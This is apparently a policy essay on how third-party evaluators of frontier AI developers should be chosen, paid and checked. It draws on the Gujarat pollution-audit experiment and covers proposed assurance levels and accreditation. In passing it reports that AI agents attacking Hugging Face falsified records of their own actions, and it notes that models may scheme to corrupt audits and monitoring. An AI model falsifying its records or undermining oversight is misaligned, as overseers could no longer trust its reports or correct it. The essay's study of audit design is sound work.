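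Apollo's other protection is "meta-transparency", its term for its right to tell readers about these limits. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement from an employee, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal weakens its conclusions. It can also list the questions it couldn't assess. This discourages OpenAI from excessive secrecy, because readers will worry much more if Apollo discloses that OpenAI withheld the evidence for nine findings out of twelve than for one. Without these notices, both reports might look complete. The summary of the monitoring exercise in the summer would have looked complete whether or not OpenAI had cut anything.

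The right is also relevant to why unravelling fails in Dye's model, where managers can hide bad news because investors don't know whether they have any. Once Apollo reports that OpenAI is withholding a piece of evidence, readers know that it exists. They still can't tell how bad it is, and Apollo may be unable to describe precisely what is missing without revealing the secret. Apollo also can't report that a document is missing if it has never heard of it.

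### Can six people examine a frontier developer?

Anthropic compared its arrangement, which gives six METR researchers employee-level access, to the resident examiners whom American regulators place in large banks. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that the banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents.

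The Hugging Face investigation suggests he is right about the volume. Its AI analysis of roughly one week of activity cost about $400,000. At that rate, analyzing a year of activity would cost about $21 million, more than a quarter of the $71 million METR raised in commitments in 2026. Most weeks would not need such close attention, but someone would have to identify the weeks that did.

Even a small team can be useful. Some American nuclear plants have only two resident inspectors, although those inspectors follow detailed rules and have a regulator's backing. One METR employee found several previously unknown flaws at Anthropic in three weeks, though this also suggests that many others remained.

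Evaluators could estimate how many flaws a system has by having two teams search it separately. Suppose one team finds six flaws, the other finds five, and two of the flaws are the same. The second team found two of the first team's six, or a third, so its own five are probably about a third of the total. That puts the total at about 15, of which the teams have found nine. The true number would probably be higher, since both teams are more likely to find the easy ones. Readers would learn much more from an estimate like this than from a list of the flaws found, and OpenAI, which has several assessors, could arrange it quite cheaply.

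Evaluators' growing sympathy with the host company is harder to measure. People who share an office with Anthropic's staff for a year may come to like them, adopt their assumptions and find it awkward to publish harsh criticism. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them disclose personal and financial ties, and imposing a waiting period before they can work for the developer or a rival. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Rotation brings in newcomers who need time to learn the company's systems, and that knowledge is much of the reason for placing evaluators inside. A less disruptive precaution is to have colleagues who have never worked inside the company review the findings before publication.

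A waiting period would also help with the companies' main worry, that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Without one, an evaluator could learn how a company trains its models and join a rival the following month. An evaluator bound by a waiting period might even be less of a risk than an ordinary employee who is free to leave for a rival.

The most serious objection is that the arrangement depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and decided what to offer them, and no current AI safety law would stop either company from ending that access after a damaging report. Embedded evaluators therefore have the same reason as other testers to soften their criticism. A company that lets evaluators in also takes legal and reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids, so competition may discourage openness.

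Publicity gives evaluators some protection. Both companies announced their agreements, and if METR's team suddenly left Anthropic's offices, journalists would want to know why. But a company could limit scrutiny less visibly by letting Apollo's four months run out and signing with a gentler evaluator, or by approving data requests a little more slowly. A contract could make this harder by giving the evaluator the right to publish a final report on everything it had examined, along with the date its access ended, the company's stated reason and any unanswered requests.

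## Who should choose, pay and check the evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI picked the evaluators who now work inside them, much as companies in other industries pick their auditors. The best evidence on what happens when someone else picks the auditor comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that changing how pollution auditors were appointed, paid and checked cut false reports by about 80 per cent.

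### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit. Under the original rules, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants under these rules paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

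Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly put the other 233 under new ones, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
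- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also took readings at some plants under the old rules for comparison. Under those rules, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely placed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new rules, the share was 23 percentage points lower. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

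Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the average difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped. The evidence that plants became cleaner is therefore weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest.

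Every plant under the new rules in Gujarat got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part worked, or whether random assignment or pooled payment would work alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still not measure anything. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when someone repeats a few readings. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. Only the accuracy bonus has some separate evidence. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but something else could have changed at the same time.

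In 2015, the state adopted a version of the reform. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence who audits which plant. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* confirms that auditors receive a predetermined fee. The plants pay this fee, but they can't use it to reward a lenient auditor. This suggests that who pays the auditor matters less than who chooses the auditor and sets the fee, though J-PAL gives no figures on false reports under the state-wide scheme.

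### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators have a similar conflict of interest. In the earlier example, an evaluator that wrote a harsh report lost one future contract on average, because the developer decided whether to renew. It would lose none if someone else assigned the work. Duflo and colleagues also cite evidence of such a bias in a more sophisticated market than Gujarat's. It comes from a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one of which charges the companies it rates while the other charges investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charges companies seemed to have more business at stake.

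Re-checking is much harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where auditors and re-checkers measured the same pollutants by the same procedures and compared them with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no such agreed measurements. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, changed enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. Ziosi and colleagues find that the whole field of managing risks from advanced AI lacks stable scientific consensus. According to UK AISI (2026), members of the international network of government testing institutes were still raising open questions about how to evaluate AI agents when they met in July 2026.

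Two honest evaluators can disagree. If each has a 60 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw, then in 24 per cent of flawed models a re-check will find a flaw that the original test missed (0.4 × 0.6). If the original evaluator is careless and finds only 30 per cent of flaws, the figure rises to 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6). Reliably telling the careless evaluator from the honest one would take about 40 re-checks of flawed models. Duflo and colleagues could compare more than 1,000 pairs of pollution readings, but an AI evaluator may test only a few models a year.

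An overseer could learn how good an evaluator is faster by planting flaws. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman to change the thing under inspection and see whether the inspector reports the change. In AI, the overseer could have 20 weaknesses secretly built into a test version of a model or its monitoring. An evaluator who finds 60 per cent of flaws would find about 12 of them, while a careless one who finds 30 per cent would find about six. The planted weaknesses would have to resemble real ones, and the developer would have to help install them without being able to tip off the evaluator.

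Random assignment is also less effective when there are few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but if only two organisations can test a model for biological risks, the developer has an even chance of getting the one it would have picked. A random choice may send a specialist in deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses, so the draw would have to take place within each speciality. For complex work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. This would suit AI too, because an evaluator may need weeks to learn a company's systems.

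### Five ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues warn in an appendix on payment that auditing can become "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. By early December, the leading developers were still choosing their own assessors, and the Illinois audit law will let them continue to do so. The table compares the main options.

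| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who could still bend the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays, with rules against conflicts | The developer | The developer | The developer, by picking a lenient evaluator |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Developers, by shaping the fund's criteria or threatening to leave |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator, or a random draw | Developers, through a fixed fee or levy | Officials who decide which evaluators qualify |
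| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers; also the developer, if it can refuse access |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer, which recovers the cost in premiums | An insurer that wants the developer's business or has capped its losses |

**Rules against conflicts** are the easiest to introduce, because everyone keeps their present role. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the lead auditor own no shares in the company, that everyone else on the team disclose theirs, and that auditors keep auditing strictly separate from consulting. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's yearly fees. An evaluator would need at least ten clients to meet the lower limit and seven to meet the higher one, which is difficult with so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues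 suggest raising the limit or having evaluators also work for other kinds of AI company. Standard contracts would also make it harder for a developer to shop around for the weakest terms. But none of these rules stops a developer from choosing an honest evaluator whose methods miss a lot.

**A pooled fund** would stop AI companies from choosing their own evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate evaluators after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

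Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, convene the founding members and provide the fund's first money. This is practical because the Forum already runs a smaller safety fund, but it would give developers influence over the new fund's first rules. For instance, if the fund approved only tests that take less than a week, developers would not need to pick a lenient evaluator, because every evaluator would be limited to short tests. Developers could also stop contributing after several unfavorable reports, unless a law made the payments compulsory.

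**A regulator** could make them compulsory and also assign the evaluators. This comes closest to the Gujarat scheme and would do most to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it would also concentrate power. Random assignment limits what an official can do in a single case, but officials would still decide who enters the draw. They could exclude an evaluator that had embarrassed the government or a favoured company. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each rejection would make this harder to hide.

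**Government testing** avoids private fees. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it larger than any of the specialist nonprofits, while its American counterpart has far less. But governments also want things from AI companies, including investment and military technology. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it wants to build trust and support confident adoption of AI, and an institute with that goal may feel some pressure to reassure people. Most government institutes publish little about their tests, so outsiders would struggle to notice it. Access is also a weak point. AISI tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's permission and could not make the company wait for its final check.

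**Insurers** lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate reports. Koivula and Tlaie cite a precedent from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system. An AI insurer could similarly offer a lower premium to a developer that passed an independent assessment.

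Boilers explode often enough for insurers to learn the odds, and each explosion does limited damage. AI catastrophes may be too rare for insurers to estimate their odds, and may do far more damage. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster costs $20 billion, the insurer bears only 2.5 per cent of the loss and has little reason to pay for a thorough search for risks. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary operational risks, such as a customer-service agent that gives away refunds, rather than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing advanced models. An insurer might also keep a bad report private and charge a higher premium.

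For the most serious risks, the best of these options is probably a compulsory levy, with an independent body that assigns accredited evaluators within each speciality. Insurers and business customers have good reason to care about everyday failures, and could still buy their own tests for them. Until a law creates such a levy, a voluntary fund would be better than letting each developer choose its own evaluators, as long as developers can't outvote everyone else on the fund's board.

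### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know how much an audit could have detected, whoever pays for it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can conclude | What may stay hidden | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Nothing glaring turned up in one system, given the time and access | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | Already |
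| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its own rules, in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed major training runs, and its safety claims hold up | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
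| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is complying even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely believes what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff from several departments, and checks that customers get the same model it is auditing. These checks would expose a company that had published only its favourable results, but AAL-2 auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

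The higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead, because developers run many versions of their models at once. An auditor might find that the public chatbot is well controlled while an internal version, which can change the company's code, is not. A correct finding can also become outdated when the developer changes a filter or adds a tool. METR's access at Anthropic, described earlier, resembles AAL-2 in most respects. It can't reach AAL-3 while Anthropic keeps details of model architecture off limits, because AAL-3 requires authority to examine any area of concern.

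AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. The hardest problem is completeness, since an auditor has to know that the company has left nothing important out. One proposed method, compute accounting, compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work it has declared. If the declared work accounts for 93 per cent of capacity, the other 7 per cent may have been idle or may have been used to train a secret model. If training a dangerous model takes only 3 per cent, the auditor can't rule one out. Even perfect accounting would not reveal that an employee had carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

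An auditor also needs continuous monitoring, because someone can switch off a safeguard moments after an inspection. The evidence that would prove a company's honesty is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Cryptography may eventually help. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing power to use on large models. Anthropic and AISI have also tested a system that keeps both the model and the evaluator's questions confidential, though only on small models that Anthropic doesn't sell.

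In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to undermine audits through sophisticated scheming. By July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified records of their own actions. Falsifying records falls well short of defeating a whole audit, but auditors at the higher levels will have to guard against deception by the models as well as by the company.

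### Minimum conditions and accreditation

Evaluators have begun to set some of their own standards. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Brundage and colleagues describe the Forum's first standard, AEF-1, as requiring that payment not depend on the results and that evaluators be free to choose their own methods and measures of success. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence, and a published assessment should state who carried it out, what it covered, and any limits on access or publication.

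SecureBio's disclosure that it had lost a day with Astra shows how such disclosures can help readers. The standard may also strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. A developer can easily replace one evaluator that insists on the right to disclose its access, but can't easily replace all the experienced ones if they all insist on it. Still, AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can hire an evaluator that doesn't follow it, and conflicts of interest can remain even when evaluators disclose them.

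Accreditation would add a check on evaluators' competence. Brundage and colleagues want a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates for specialities such as biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through certified staff and quality controls, and lose it for serious failures. Governments could then require accredited auditors when they buy AI for hospitals or the armed forces.

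Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods, so that people can't audit a company they have just left or join one they have just audited. This is a significant constraint in such a small field. If an evaluator with 30 staff hires six people a year from developers, a two-year rule would bar up to 12 of them at any time from auditing their former employers. They suggest letting recent employees take narrow technical roles under an independent lead auditor. The lead auditor might then lead in name only, while a former employee does the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors personally sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

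### An auditor of auditors

Enron's collapse shows why auditors need checking too. According to Koivula and Tlaie, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private nonprofit decides who may audit companies listed on American stock markets, investigates auditors and fines them.

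Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, for example by having another auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The government would approve its standards, but as a private organisation it could pay more than a government department and hire people who might otherwise join a developer. It could also run a public tracker of each company's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

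Under the American reform, companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The PCAOB re-checks audits, as the Gujarat experiment did, but does not assign auditors at random. Duflo and colleagues consider re-checks alone a weak incentive. A PCAOB for AI would probably work better if it also assigned the auditors.

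Suppose a lenient report brings an evaluator future business worth $1 million, and the oversight body re-checks one audit in five and always recognises leniency. The penalty would have to exceed $5 million to deter leniency, which a small nonprofit couldn't pay. The body could instead threaten to withdraw the evaluator's accreditation, but if only two organisations can test for biological risks, banning one would halve the supply. Both would know this, so they might not believe the threat. Assigning evaluators to developers would remove the $1 million gain, and a modest penalty would then be enough.

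### Capture, box-ticking and scarce experts

An industry captures its overseer when the overseer starts to serve the industry instead of the public. The risk of capture is considerable in AI because most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to. Brundage and colleagues want the oversight body to have several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments would appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control the body. This would protect its independence, but governments disagree about AI, so it might also slow decisions about a technology that changes within months.

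Auditors could capture the body too. Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that carry out assessments or may sell them, so they stand to gain if governments require more audits. This is a reason to scrutinise the paper's estimates of cost and feasibility. But several of its proposals, such as limits on revenue from one client and the power to withdraw accreditation, would constrain the co-authors' own employers.

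The objection with the most evidence is that audits can become box-ticking. Gujarat's old system had certified four-person teams and a standard report format, yet 29 per cent of the readings were still falsely reported as compliant. AI auditors have less to build on, since *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) finds that few existing resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they work in practice. Very detailed standards would soon be out of date, while very loose ones would let developers shop for a favourable opinion. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. An oversight body could then judge auditors by what they find in repeated audits and planted tests, results they can't fake by completing a form well.

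There aren't enough experts to carry out all these proposals. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Money is a smaller obstacle. The $50 million that one large company might pay into Koivula and Tlaie's fund would cover as many as 50 audits at AAL-2 prices, which is probably far more than the field could do well. If a law suddenly required that many, auditors would have an incentive to rush them. It would be better to start with the most capable models and spend part of the money on training auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academics, including graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

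Strict entry rules could make the shortage of evaluators worse. Koivula and Tlaie would require evaluators to have a record of successful red teaming, but a new group can't build one if only approved evaluators get access to models. Established evaluators may help write the rules, and they have little reason to make entry easy for rivals. Fear of lawsuits is another barrier, because a developer could ruin a small evaluator by suing it over a report that hurt sales. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow best practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue.

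They would also let people without accreditation do limited work under an accredited lead, which gives newcomers some experience but keeps them dependent on the established firms. A more open option could be to let anyone apply to search a test system for planted flaws. A three-person team that found 15 out of 20 would have shown more skill than a large consultancy that found five.
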